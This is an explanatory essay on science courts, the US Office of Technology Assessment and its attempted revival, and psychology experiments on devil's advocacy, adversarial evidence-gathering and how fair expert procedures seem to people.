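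The agency that became the US Department of Energy had no such trouble when it used a similar procedure in spring 1977 to assess 11 alternative designs for fusion reactors. Officials chose the procedure because they thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Advocates, who had usually helped develop the design, defended it, and critics looked for weaknesses. A panel then scored each design on its physics, the technology it would need and how desirable the reactor would be.

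James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased, although some critics misunderstood their role or did not take it seriously enough. When the advocates produced convincing evidence, critics sometimes changed sides, which a lawyer could hardly do in the middle of a case. Decker thought the scores were useful for forcing the panel to make hard choices, but he valued the scrutiny of individual issues more.

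This was the most practical of the trials, and it broke two of Kantrowitz's rules. The panel included plasma physicists, who were judging their own field, and it assessed the desirability of a reactor, which is partly a value judgement. Kantrowitz thought the trial worked because the agency could insist on the procedure. The agency was also deciding which designs to develop further, so the scientists had good reason to take part.

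Kantrowitz also claimed some credit for a science court that was never held. In early 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed one on routine breast X-rays, and reported that the possibility was enough to make the relevant societies agree on guidelines. The societies may have been close to agreement already.

Kantrowitz later ran several hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth College on whether leaking chemicals had harmed residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and whether the "Star Wars" missile-defence system was feasible. The hearings were more like seminars than trials. Mazur says that in these hearings and in his own exercise, the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and that the claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that existing knowledge could not settle. He reports no comparison with an ordinary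 seminar on the same subjects, so it is hard to know how much the format contributed to these results.

The Federation of American Scientists organised a science court to inform the World Bank about a policy on global warming. One participant, writing in The Scientist's *Science Court*, came away "much discouraged" and complained that the process was litigious and adversarial.

### What the critics objected to

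Many critics thought it impossible to separate facts from values. Casper argued that choosing the significant questions usually involves political judgement. Martin, who wanted to see the court tried, found value judgements hidden in the science as well. For example, a model of nuclear accidents needs a failure rate for reactor valves even if nobody knows the true rate, and choosing a cautious number over a hopeful one is a decision about how to act when the facts are unknown.

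Mazur called the objection a red herring. He accepted that every statement of fact involves some values but thought it necessary to remove only the blatant ones that divided the two sides. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power can both ask how many cancers a given amount of radiation will cause, even if they disagree about how many are tolerable. He never had serious trouble framing such questions in the trials. Martin's solution was to identify hidden assumptions in the report and explain how they affected the certainty of the answer.

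These answers address the questions well, but the verdicts can also contain value judgements. Mazur and colleagues describe a study that finds more colon cancer among people exposed to radiation. If radiation were harmless, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 6 per cent of the time. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the study has not found an effect, although it plainly suggests one. They treat this as a danger of precise wording. But setting the standard also means choosing between two kinds of mistake, because a stricter standard misses more real dangers and a looser one raises more false alarms. People who disagree about nuclear power will often disagree about which mistake is worse. The judges could avoid making that choice for the legislature by reporting the 6 per cent figure instead of declaring the claim true or false.

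Other critics feared that the court would have too much authority. The environmental campaigner Barry Commoner saw the plan as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin worried that readers would overlook the qualifications and treat the findings as definitive. Supporters replied that the court's report would not be binding and would state what remained unknown. In an exchange of letters in 1976, Hurwitz and Kantrowitz agreed that the court must not recommend policies. Kantrowitz thought that doing so would destroy its influence.

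A science court needs some authority to be useful. Mazur and colleagues hoped it would inform people who had not yet taken a side, though they did not expect it to convert partisans. They predicted that if a court found grounds to doubt the safety of fluoridated water, many undecided people would come to oppose fluoridation. An inconclusive finding could have the same effect with less justification. Suppose somebody claims that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. The judges could not rule out every possible harm, so they would have to leave the question open, and the public might conclude that scientists had doubts about apple juice.

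That would be false balance, and the people who make such claims can word them to sound precise. One opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a court to consider whether there was "probable cause" to believe that their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction would satisfy that claim. A referee who allows such statements weakens the hearing.

Casper's point about choosing the questions also applies to the court as a whole, because whoever sets the question can strongly influence the answer. This happened when the Operations Research Society judged the missile-defence witnesses mainly on the subject that one side considered more important. The task force's design gave some protection, since each side would write its own factual statements, and Kantrowitz's reply on Minnesota would also have allowed more issues into the discussion. But neither changes who decides which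 dispute goes to court, and in Minnesota the governor and the utilities preferred the question that suited the farmers least.

Choosing judges was also a problem because, as the critic Richard Talbott argued, anyone competent to understand a dispute would probably have firm views on it already. The task force proposed drawing judges from neighbouring fields, but judges from more distant fields have to take more on trust. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because it puts fairness first. The fusion critics who changed their minds are some evidence against his view, though they didn't have to answer to an angry public. Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedures test his claim more directly.

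### Debate without a verdict

By 1993 Mazur had decided that the science court did not need judges. If the data could not settle any of the remaining disputes, the judges would only report that nobody knew. He proposed that a referee help the two sides write down which facts they agreed on and which they did not. This would also satisfy the critics who feared an authoritarian court.

Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, had already suggested something close to this, which he called a "conflict-clarifying conference". Each side would submit a paper setting out its data and reasoning. The two sides would then work with a referee to write a joint document listing what they agreed on and explaining, in the same terms, why they could not agree on the rest. Scroggin did not propose a ruling because he thought general agreement was the only acceptable definition of a scientific fact.

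Leaving out the judges makes the procedure cheaper and less threatening, but it gives each side a veto over the list of agreed facts. Suppose nine studies find that a chemical is harmless, one small study finds a risk, and the expert who relies on the small study will not concede. The joint document will list the risk as disputed, just as it would if the studies had split five to five. A legislator who cannot read the studies cannot tell these cases apart. Judges could do so by estimating how likely the risk is to be real. This fits Martin's requirement that any procedure should indicate how reliable its answers are and quantify the uncertainty where possible.

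Some procedures rely on the participants' good behaviour instead of cross-examination. In the National Coal Policy Project, environmentalists and people from the coal industry worked together on solutions and promised not to withhold relevant information or question each other's motives without good reason. The sponsors were pleased with the result, but Martin noted that the approach depends heavily on goodwill. Cross-examination is more useful when the two sides have little goodwill.

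Martin wanted existing agencies to adopt the main elements of the procedure, without creating a new institution. A grand court might suit a few questions of national importance, but it would be absurd to convene one over a few thousand dollars in NASA's budget. Agencies could adjust the procedure to the money at stake, but they would need some form of cross-examination, an impartial referee or judge, and a clear statement of what remained uncertain. He thought officials would accept this more readily than a new body that reduced their authority.

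A legislative committee could likewise ask opposing experts to exchange factual statements before a hearing and put only the disputed ones on the agenda, so that members did not spend their few minutes of questions on uncontested points. It would still face the reluctance that Mazur found, because the side with the votes has little to gain from a closer look at its facts, so the committee would have to make the exchange a condition of testifying.

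## Why did legislatures mostly choose neutral advisers?

A science court needs two willing sides, and Mazur found that the side winning the policy fight usually had to be pushed to take part. A neutral office can start work as soon as the legislature pays for it. Most parliaments have at least a general research service. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on the likely effects of new technology, was by its own staff's account the first agency of its kind. Congress created it in 1972, relied on it for two decades and closed it in 1995.

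### A rival to the executive

OTA began as something close to a competing panel. In the 1960s, members of both parties complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) concludes that Congress created the office more out of a wish for independent advice than out of worry about the side effects of technology. Senator Hubert Humphrey told an early meeting of its board that OTA could give the executive "some healthy competition of ideas".

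The original bill to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have given it an 11-person board, with four members of Congress and four people appointed by the President. The other three seats were for the heads of two existing agencies and OTA's own director. Representative Jack Brooks counted those three as presidential votes too, which gave the President's side seven votes to Congress's four. The House voted for a board made up entirely of members of Congress. A compromise with the Senate then set the board at six senators and six representatives, with the parties equal in each chamber. Neither party could win a vote alone, because a majority took seven votes and each party had six. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the two chambers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

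Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* links experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve. OTA fits that theory well. An adviser to a minister can do well by pleasing one person, but OTA had to satisfy both parties on its board, the committee chairs who requested studies and the appropriators who paid for them. Taking a side to please some of them would have offended others who could cut its budget, so neutrality was the safest policy even for staff with strong opinions.

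The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) learned slowly to stay out of partisan disputes. Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chairman of its board, proposed its first study because drug manufacturers and government experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony about generic drugs. The board approved the study without waiting to consult its council of outside experts. *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) described the office as a battleground for partisan politics, although the dispute was more about how the office operated than about the quality of its work. By then the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chairman had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The second director drew up his own list of topics and left after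 about a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, went back to answering Congress's requests, and the board stopped involving itself in hiring and in choosing advisory panels.

### Opponents inside a neutral office

An OTA study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. A team of two to six staff then hired contractors, held workshops and consulted an advisory panel that included experts and interested parties who disagreed. Outsiders reviewed the draft in several rounds. A full assessment took about 18 months and typically ran to 300 pages or more (Reppert 1988, *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*).

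OTA had its own adversarial procedure, in which opponents argued in front of its staff instead of legislators. This saved legislators a great deal of time, but they had to trust the staff to report the argument fairly.

The report then set out options. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* gives an example from 1980, when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that the police could trace them after a bombing. Manufacturers said the markers would be costly and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help the police but that they raised concerns about safety and cost, and it described the trade-offs of each policy without choosing one. Congress declined to require the markers, as the manufacturers wanted, but members had OTA's analysis to check the manufacturers' claims against.

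OTA could be blunter about facts. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to investigate leaks. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but not reliably show whether lying had caused it, and Congress temporarily blocked the expansion.

Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress prefer options to consensus recommendations like those the National Academies produce, because they want to make up their own minds. But Representative George Brown, who sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), thought the office should at least be able to say which option was best. Many OTA staff believed the law forbade this, but *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, found that it did not.

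### The missile-defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles that soon became known as "Star Wars". The following year OTA published a paper on it by Ashton Carter, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". His estimate of the likelihood is a technical forecast, but his statement about national policy comes close to a recommendation, which gave critics something to attack even if the forecast was right.

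Pentagon officials called the paper technically flawed and asked OTA to withdraw it. The administration also accused the office of exposing defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, and he didn't. A Heritage Foundation paper, which otherwise complimented OTA on its independence and quality control, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. It also noted that experts from the Pentagon's missile-defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the OTA paper's accuracy.

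The forecast seems to have proved accurate. By 1988 Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's work on international security, was claiming that even the Pentagon's missile-defence office would agree with the main findings. But he was defending his own programme, and a near-perfect shield was the easiest version of the plan to reject. As with Safeguard, a senator might also have wanted to know whether a partial defence would be worth the money.

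The review was less successful. Because Gibbons had picked the reviewers, their approval could reassure only people who already trusted him. He could have let the Pentagon name one of the three. OTA could then have corrected any mistake that reviewer found, and if there were none, the critics would have lost one of their best arguments. Instead, Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Ted Stevens, the Republican vice-chairman of OTA's own board, complained that OTA had tried to be a focal point for dissidents.

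The office survived the attack, but Kunkle says it largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. If so, the Pentagon may have discouraged other papers even though it failed to suppress one.

### What OTA's own staff found

In 1992 Gibbons authorised five of his staff to examine the quality of OTA's policy analysis. They read 18 reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes.

| Problem | Reports affected, out of 18 |
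|---|---|
| Lapses of objectivity | 7 |
| Explicit or implicit recommendations | 7 |
| Little or no analysis of the options | about 8 |
| Poor or only fair analysis of where interested parties stood | 6 |

The programme managers had chosen the reports, so the sample may make the office look better than it was. But four former congressional staff who assessed 12 reports for the same review found lapses of objectivity in five, a similar proportion.

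The reviewers heard no complaint that OTA consistently favoured Democrats or Republicans. They thought one report could be accused of outright advocacy and some others had left things out, perhaps because of blind spots in the values or beliefs of the analysts and the people who checked their drafts. Only a few of the 18 reports offered an option for reducing the federal government's role. The staff thought this might be reasonable in advice to a federal legislature, but recognised that it could look like ideological bias.

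A simple calculation shows why outside review catches some mistakes much better than others. Suppose 20 people review a draft, and each has a 15 per cent chance of noticing any given slip. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the mistake follows from an assumption that 19 of the 20 reviewers share, only one reviewer could notice it, and the chance of catching it falls to 15 per cent. Replacing five of the 19 with people who reject the assumption raises the chance to 62 per cent (1 − 0.85⁶), and the review is just as good at catching ordinary slips. OTA's mixed panels presumably helped in this way when the interested parties disagreed about an assumption, but could not help when all the parties took it for granted.

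The options were often the weakest part of an OTA report. Project directors said they had developed many of them by brainstorming or by "sitting and thinking". A list of options without estimates of their cost or effect offends nobody, but it does not help a member choose. It can also make the options look equally good when one is clearly better. Many of the congressional staff interviewed for the review said OTA might be obliged to identify the better option when the evidence was overwhelming. Seven reports made recommendations, but the reviewers thought only three had supported them well.

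### Why so few people needed it

After the 1994 elections, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and wanted to cut spending. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), acknowledged the office's "invaluable service" but said that other agencies did the same work. OTA had received $21.3 million for 1995.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* argues that neutrality had left OTA with few enemies but no constituency, and that it might have survived with one party's support. This is only partly convincing. OTA did have enemies, because many Republicans thought it presented liberal ideas as science. It also had defenders in both parties. The Office of Technology Assessment's final annual report lists members who introduced amendments to save its funding, including Kennedy, the conservative senator Orrin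 Hatch and even Stevens. An alliance with one party would also have been risky. Democrats had controlled the House from OTA's founding, so they would have been the obvious ally, but they were in the minority by 1995, when Congress cut OTA's funding.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Congressional Research Service were also neutral, and Congress kept them. Bimber, quoted by Cato Unbound, observed that OTA's contribution to policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other support agencies. Members can turn to CBO to find out what a bill will cost, but they could pass almost any bill without consulting OTA.

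The Federation of American Scientists, which supports reviving OTA, thinks the office closed because too few members ever used it. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful", but this doesn't show that many members used it. Ordinary members could not commission a study. By the time of the internal review, the average report took 24 months, as long as a whole Congress, so even a committee that requested one on its first day might not receive it before that Congress ended. Some late reports did prove useful. When somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, members of Congress cited an OTA report from 1993.

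While Congress was debating whether to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Kunkle wrote that the office had avoided controversy to earn its reputation and had come to resemble the Congressional Research Service as a result. In Kunkle's view, this resemblance made it easier to argue that the Research Service could take over OTA's work.

The German Bundestag asks less of its neutral advisers. Its research service only summarises the science, and members hear the arguments at expert hearings. This lets the research service avoid taking sides, but members must reconcile its summaries with the testimony themselves.

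### Checking forecasts against events

Much of CBO's advice consists of numbers that can be checked against later results, a safeguard that OTA could hardly have used. CBO found and published the 6 per cent error in its projection of 2025 revenue without needing an opponent to point it out.

Comparing old forecasts with what happened can reveal a mistake that every forecaster shares. For example, CBO's five-year forecasts of interest rates were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points. A competing panel of private forecasters would not have exposed this error, because their forecasts were too high by about as much.

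Unfortunately, it can take decades. Suppose that individual five-year forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the bias of 1.2. The average of *n* independent errors then has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*, and the bias will be twice that when

*n* = (2 × 1.5/1.2)² ≈ 6

Forecasts made a year apart mostly cover the same years, so it takes about 30 years to collect the six independent forecasts needed to detect a bias. Detecting a bias half as large would take 125 years. An opponent with a different model of interest rates could object on the day the forecast was published, although nobody would know yet who was right.

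The method also needs an outcome to compare with the advice. If Congress rejects a bill, nobody will find out whether its cost estimate was accurate. The same is true of most of the options in an OTA report.

### After 1995

Congress gradually handed technology assessment to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor. GAO published its first assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, after the National Academies had convened two meetings with 35 outside experts. By 2019, it had produced only 16. That year, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

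The loss of OTA may also have weakened committee hearings. In *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, Mclaren summarises work by Ban and colleagues, reporting that committees that had relied on OTA have since been unable to attract as many experts from research organisations. Congress also cut other budgets in 1995, so the closure may not be the only cause.

GAO's science office still lacks a secure basis in law. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a bill drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in July 2026, would authorise the office for ten years at $13.4 million a year. GAO's head would appoint its director after consulting congressional committees. The commission also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, which would give Congress its own science and technology adviser. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved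 proposals to cut GAO's overall budget by 49 per cent, according to *OTA*, a page from CSRL, a group that wants the Office of Technology Assessment restored.

The latest attempt to revive OTA itself is a bill that four Democrats and one Republican introduced in the House on 29 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that it would restore the bipartisan board, let any member ask for technical help, and require an answer within 14 days. The board would have to balance the number of full assessments requested by each party as far as practicable, and the director would report annually on each party's share of requests. The bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025),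 less than a third of OTA's 1995 budget even before adjusting for inflation.

Opening the office to every member should increase demand for it, and publishing figures on requests would make favouritism easier to spot. But the blind spots OTA's staff found in 1993 came from the people who wrote and reviewed the reports, so balancing the requests would not have removed them. Two weeks is also very little time to find a reviewer who disagrees.

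## Do adversarial procedures improve human judgement in experiments?

A research office with two weeks to answer a member of Congress could ask one of its own analysts to argue against the draft. This would cost far less than a second panel or a science court, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether it works. Other experiments have tested whether partisan advocates bring a judge better evidence than neutral investigators. An experiment can change the procedure and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with the missile-defence hearings of 1968 and 1969. But researchers have measured success in very different ways, including the number of ideas people had, the facts they gathered and how fair the procedure seemed. A procedure can improve any of these without making decisions more accurate.

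### Assigning someone to object

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever he or she believes. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which created the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood, according to psychologist Charlan Nemeth's article *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In a related technique called dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative.

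Earlier experiments had found that groups using a devil's advocate or a counter-proposal made better strategic decisions than groups that sought consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to explain why. They compared the quality of each group's recommendations and underlying assumptions with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using either technique did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Organised disagreement seems to have helped groups use their members' existing abilities.

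Beating the average member is a modest achievement. Suppose four managers' own plans would score 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10, an average of 6. A group plan that scores 7 beats the average but is worse than the best member's plan. A committee that could reliably recognise its best adviser would do better to follow that person, and would have little need for a procedure. Strategic decisions also seldom have a known right answer, so ratings of their quality depend partly on who judges them.

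Comparing challenged advice with unchallenged advice is closer to legislative work. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise more than 20 years of research as showing that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improved group performance over expert-based approaches without conflict. This supports having somebody argue against a briefing before members rely on it, but it leaves open whether a colleague who only plays that role can replace someone who actually disagrees.

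### Does the objector have to mean it?

Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing this in 1998. Groups of four considered how much compensation a personal injury victim should receive for pain and suffering. The members sat at one table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. The experimenters scripted all the opinions that appeared to come from other members.

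All the participants initially favoured compensation of less than $150,000, and each learned that two other group members agreed. In some groups the remaining member also seemed to agree. In others, that member argued for much higher compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and made exactly the same arguments either way. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

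People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of their original position. The exercise seems to have helped them rehearse their reasons for that position, although it is meant to make people question their views.

Perhaps the participants simply doubted that the devil's advocate believed the arguments. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested that explanation with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same objections in every version except the sincerity of the role:

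| What the group knew about the objector | Effect on the group's solutions |
|---|---|
| Sincerely disagreed, with no assigned role | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Devil's advocate whose own view was unknown | No significant improvement |
| Devil's advocate who really agreed with the majority | No significant improvement |
| Devil's advocate who really believed the objections | No significant improvement |

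The result in the last row is surprising. The objector held the same view as the sincere dissenter and made the same case, and everyone knew the objector held that view, yet being asked to play the part removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to a role because someone playing one cannot be persuaded to change position. Her article reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, so it is hard to judge how much a legislature would lose by relying on role-play.

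The scripts made this a clean test of how an audience reacts, but they removed the main practical reason for assigning a critic, which is to find flaws that nobody has noticed. A real devil's advocate can spend a week looking for them, while the one in the experiment could only deliver objections that the sincere dissenter also had. An analyst who spots a wrong figure in a cost estimate helps the committee even if nobody thinks more creatively as a result.

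The experiments also did not test whether people reached the right answer. Nemeth argues that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes the majority consider more information and options. This is useful when a group needs ideas, but may be less so when the evidence strongly favours one side, because giving both sides equal thought could move a committee away from the truth.

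The result suggests a problem for bodies that reserve a seat for a likely dissenter. A union nominee on the German Council of Economic Experts may sincerely believe a minority opinion, but colleagues who regard dissent as part of the nominee's job may discount it, much as Nemeth's participants discounted the devil's advocate who believed the objections. The comparison is only suggestive, because the German nominee is not reading a script and can respond to colleagues.

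Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied people whose work was closer to that of legislative staff. Their 201 participants were employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether groups sought information that would mainly support the option they already favoured.

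Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was part of the explanation, which is plausible because a group that feels sure of its choice has little reason to look for evidence against it. A committee shows a similar bias when it decides to back a bill and then asks its research service only for examples of the policy working.

The 201 participants made up only 67 groups, or about 17 for each combination of conditions if the researchers divided them evenly. Unlike most legislators, managers in a laboratory can also change their minds without having to explain it to a party whip or to voters who heard them promise the opposite.

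These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different comparisons. Schweiger and Sandberg found that assigned opposition worked better than a search for consensus, while Nemeth and colleagues and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that it worked less well than sincere opposition. A committee should therefore look first for a qualified person who really disagrees. On some questions there may be no such person, and an assigned critic is then better than none if the critic has time to do original work.

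### Do advocates find more evidence?

Defenders of the Anglo-American trial argue that two partisan lawyers uncover more of the relevant facts than officials who serve the court. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tests this claim.

In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in an invented criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had quarrelled in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed.

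The students bought facts about the case with points that they had an incentive to save, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half had the job of advancing one man's interests and would earn more if he won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also told each student which job the other attorney supposedly had, and fixed in advance whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found would favour that student's side.

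The table shows the average number of facts that students bought when both attorneys had the same kind of job.

| Share of facts favouring the attorney's side | Advocate facing an advocate | Neutral attorney facing a neutral attorney |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50 per cent | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75 per cent | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Advocates searched significantly harder than neutral attorneys only when the evidence was going against them. They then bought an average of 26 facts across both kinds of opponent, 28 per cent more than the average of about 20 for neutral attorneys. Under the economic argument for advocates, both sides should try harder, but here an advocate with a strong case was no more motivated than anybody else.

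The total effort hardly changed either. When the facts favoured one side by three to one, the two advocates together bought 44.5 facts and the two neutral attorneys 42.5. When the facts were evenly balanced, the neutral pair bought slightly more, 43.2 to 39.2. Differences of this size mean little because each average comes from only eight or ten students. The label "favourable" was arbitrary for the neutral attorneys, who had no side, but the averages in the first and last rows of their column still differ by 4.5 facts.

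What the attorneys did with the facts differed enormously. Neutral attorneys passed on nearly the same mixture they had found. Advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. Lind and colleagues measured this with an index on which 0 means that the attorney preserved the original mixture and 1 means that every fact transmitted was favourable. An advocate with weak evidence and an opposing advocate scored 0.812 on average. The share of favourable facts therefore rose from 25 per cent of what the advocate found to about

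0.25 + 0.812 × 0.75 ≈ 0.86

or 86 per cent of what the judge received. If the other attorney was neutral, the figure was even higher, at about 96 per cent. Advocates were a little more candid when they faced another advocate, which the researchers had not expected. It would be encouraging if the prospect of a determined opponent restrained people, but a submission that is 86 per cent favourable when the evidence is 75 per cent unfavourable is still very misleading by itself.

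The usual answer is that the other side's submission restores the balance. It may not, because the weaker side has searched harder. Suppose that each advocate passes on every favourable fact and nothing else, and that the two never find the same fact. The weaker side submits 25 per cent of 27.5 facts, which is about 6.9. The stronger side submits 75 per cent of 17, or about 12.8. The weaker side's share of the evidence before the judge is then

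6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) ≈ 35 per cent

although its share of the underlying facts is only 25 per cent. If both had searched equally hard, the judge would have seen the correct proportion. Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, cites the 1973 study for the conclusion that adversarial presentation produces a systematic bias, and this calculation shows one way it can happen without anyone lying.

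The experiment was a little unfair to the advocates. Because the experimenters had fixed the proportion of favourable facts, a losing attorney who kept searching could only find more facts in the same proportion. In a real inquiry, further searching might show that the early evidence was unrepresentative. The attorneys also worked in separate cubicles and could not answer each other's submissions, so the experiment tested advocacy without rebuttal. It resembles a committee reading written evidence from opposing lobbyists more than a formal debate.

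### Splitting the difference

A judge who cannot tell which side is right may be tempted to compromise. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied cases in which the proceedings had not revealed the decisive facts. The people deciding did not draw the inferences that an economic theory had predicted they would draw from this failure, but they were more inclined to divide the money at stake equally in the adversarial version than in the inquisitorial one.

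An equal split is reasonable if the judge has learned nothing. It becomes false balance when the evidence is incomplete but favours one side. Suppose two regions each claim the whole of a $10 million fund and, on the evidence, the first has an 80 per cent chance of being entitled to it. A committee that gives each region $5 million is certain to misplace $5 million. If it gives everything to the first region, it misplaces $10 million one time in five, or $2 million on average.

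A cautious committee may dislike the chance of being completely wrong. It could give the first region $8 million and the second $2 million, which would misplace $3.2 million on average and at most $8 million. The equal split ignores the evidence, but it may be the easiest to defend in public because it treats both sides the same.

The choice of experts can create false balance before the judge hears a word. In US civil cases, as Sevier describes the practice, each side can interview as many experts as it likes and need not reveal the ones it decided not to hire. Suppose only one expert in ten accepts a company's claim that its product is harmless. If the company interviews 20 experts at random, the chance that at least one will support it is

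1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

A hearing can feature one expert on each side even when the profession is divided nine to one. Both witnesses may be competent and sincere, and cross-examination will not necessarily reveal how few experts share one witness's view. A committee could guard against this by asking each side how many experts it approached and what they said. It could also ask a neutral adviser to estimate how expert opinion is divided and how independently the experts formed their views, and present that estimate alongside the testimony.

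### Feeling heard and being right

People often judge a procedure by whether it lets them speak. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who helped run the 1973 experiment, thought that people want control over the evidence because it gives them some control over the outcome. A rival theory is that being heard makes people feel respected as members of society. Sevier reports that people value a chance to explain their case even when they know it cannot change the decision, which fits the second theory better.

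Asking participants about an adversarial procedure is a poor way to find out whether it corrects mistakes. Farmers who have testified against a power line may think a hearing much fairer than a report by officials, even if their testimony taught the committee nothing. Their reaction is still a good reason to hold hearings.

Sevier measured the two impressions separately. In his first experiment, 142 Americans recruited online imagined themselves as possible litigants and read about a patient who sued a drug company after its blood-pressure medicine made her ill. Some read that each side would hire its own expert and could cross-examine the other's. The rest read that the court would appoint one independent expert, whom nobody could cross-examine. All participants then rated the procedure on scales from 1 to 7.

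The participants rated the adversarial procedure 4.2 for accuracy and 4.8 for legitimacy, which included whether it gave people a voice and treated them with dignity. They rated the court's own expert 5.1 for accuracy but 3.8 for legitimacy. A version with 55 participants, about a criminal case over a dog bite, produced the same pattern. In a further study of 241 people, the court's expert led by 0.74 points on accuracy (about half a standard deviation), and the adversarial procedure led by 0.4 points on legitimacy (about 0.3 of a standard deviation).

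Sevier then added two compromises. In one, each side chose its own expert from a court-approved pool. In the other, which he called a redesigned science court, the court chose an expert from a qualified pool, whom both sides could cross-examine. The table gives the average ratings from 280 participants, each of whom read about one procedure.

| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
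|---|---|---|---|
| Court's expert, with cross-examination | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Court's expert, no cross-examination | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Each side's own expert, from an approved pool | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Each side's own expert | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Participants preferred the redesigned court by a wide margin and rated it highest on both other measures. Approving the experts in advance made almost no difference when the parties still hired them, so people seem to have cared more about whom the expert worked for than about prior approval. Cross-examination probably explains most of the gap between the first two rows, although only one of the two descriptions mentioned a qualified pool.

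In this last comparison, the ratings for the two traditional procedures match those from the original drug case almost exactly, including their standard deviations, so Sevier probably used the same answers in both. This does not affect the preference for the redesigned court, but the table should not count as a second confirmation of the trade-off between accuracy and legitimacy.

In these studies, "accuracy" means how accurate people expected a procedure to be after reading a short description. The case had no known right answer, so participants could not tell whether a procedure they trusted had produced a mistake. They also imagined being a party to a dispute, like the farmers at the hearing, whereas a committee member has to judge it. The results are therefore more useful for predicting whether the public will accept a procedure than what members will learn from it.

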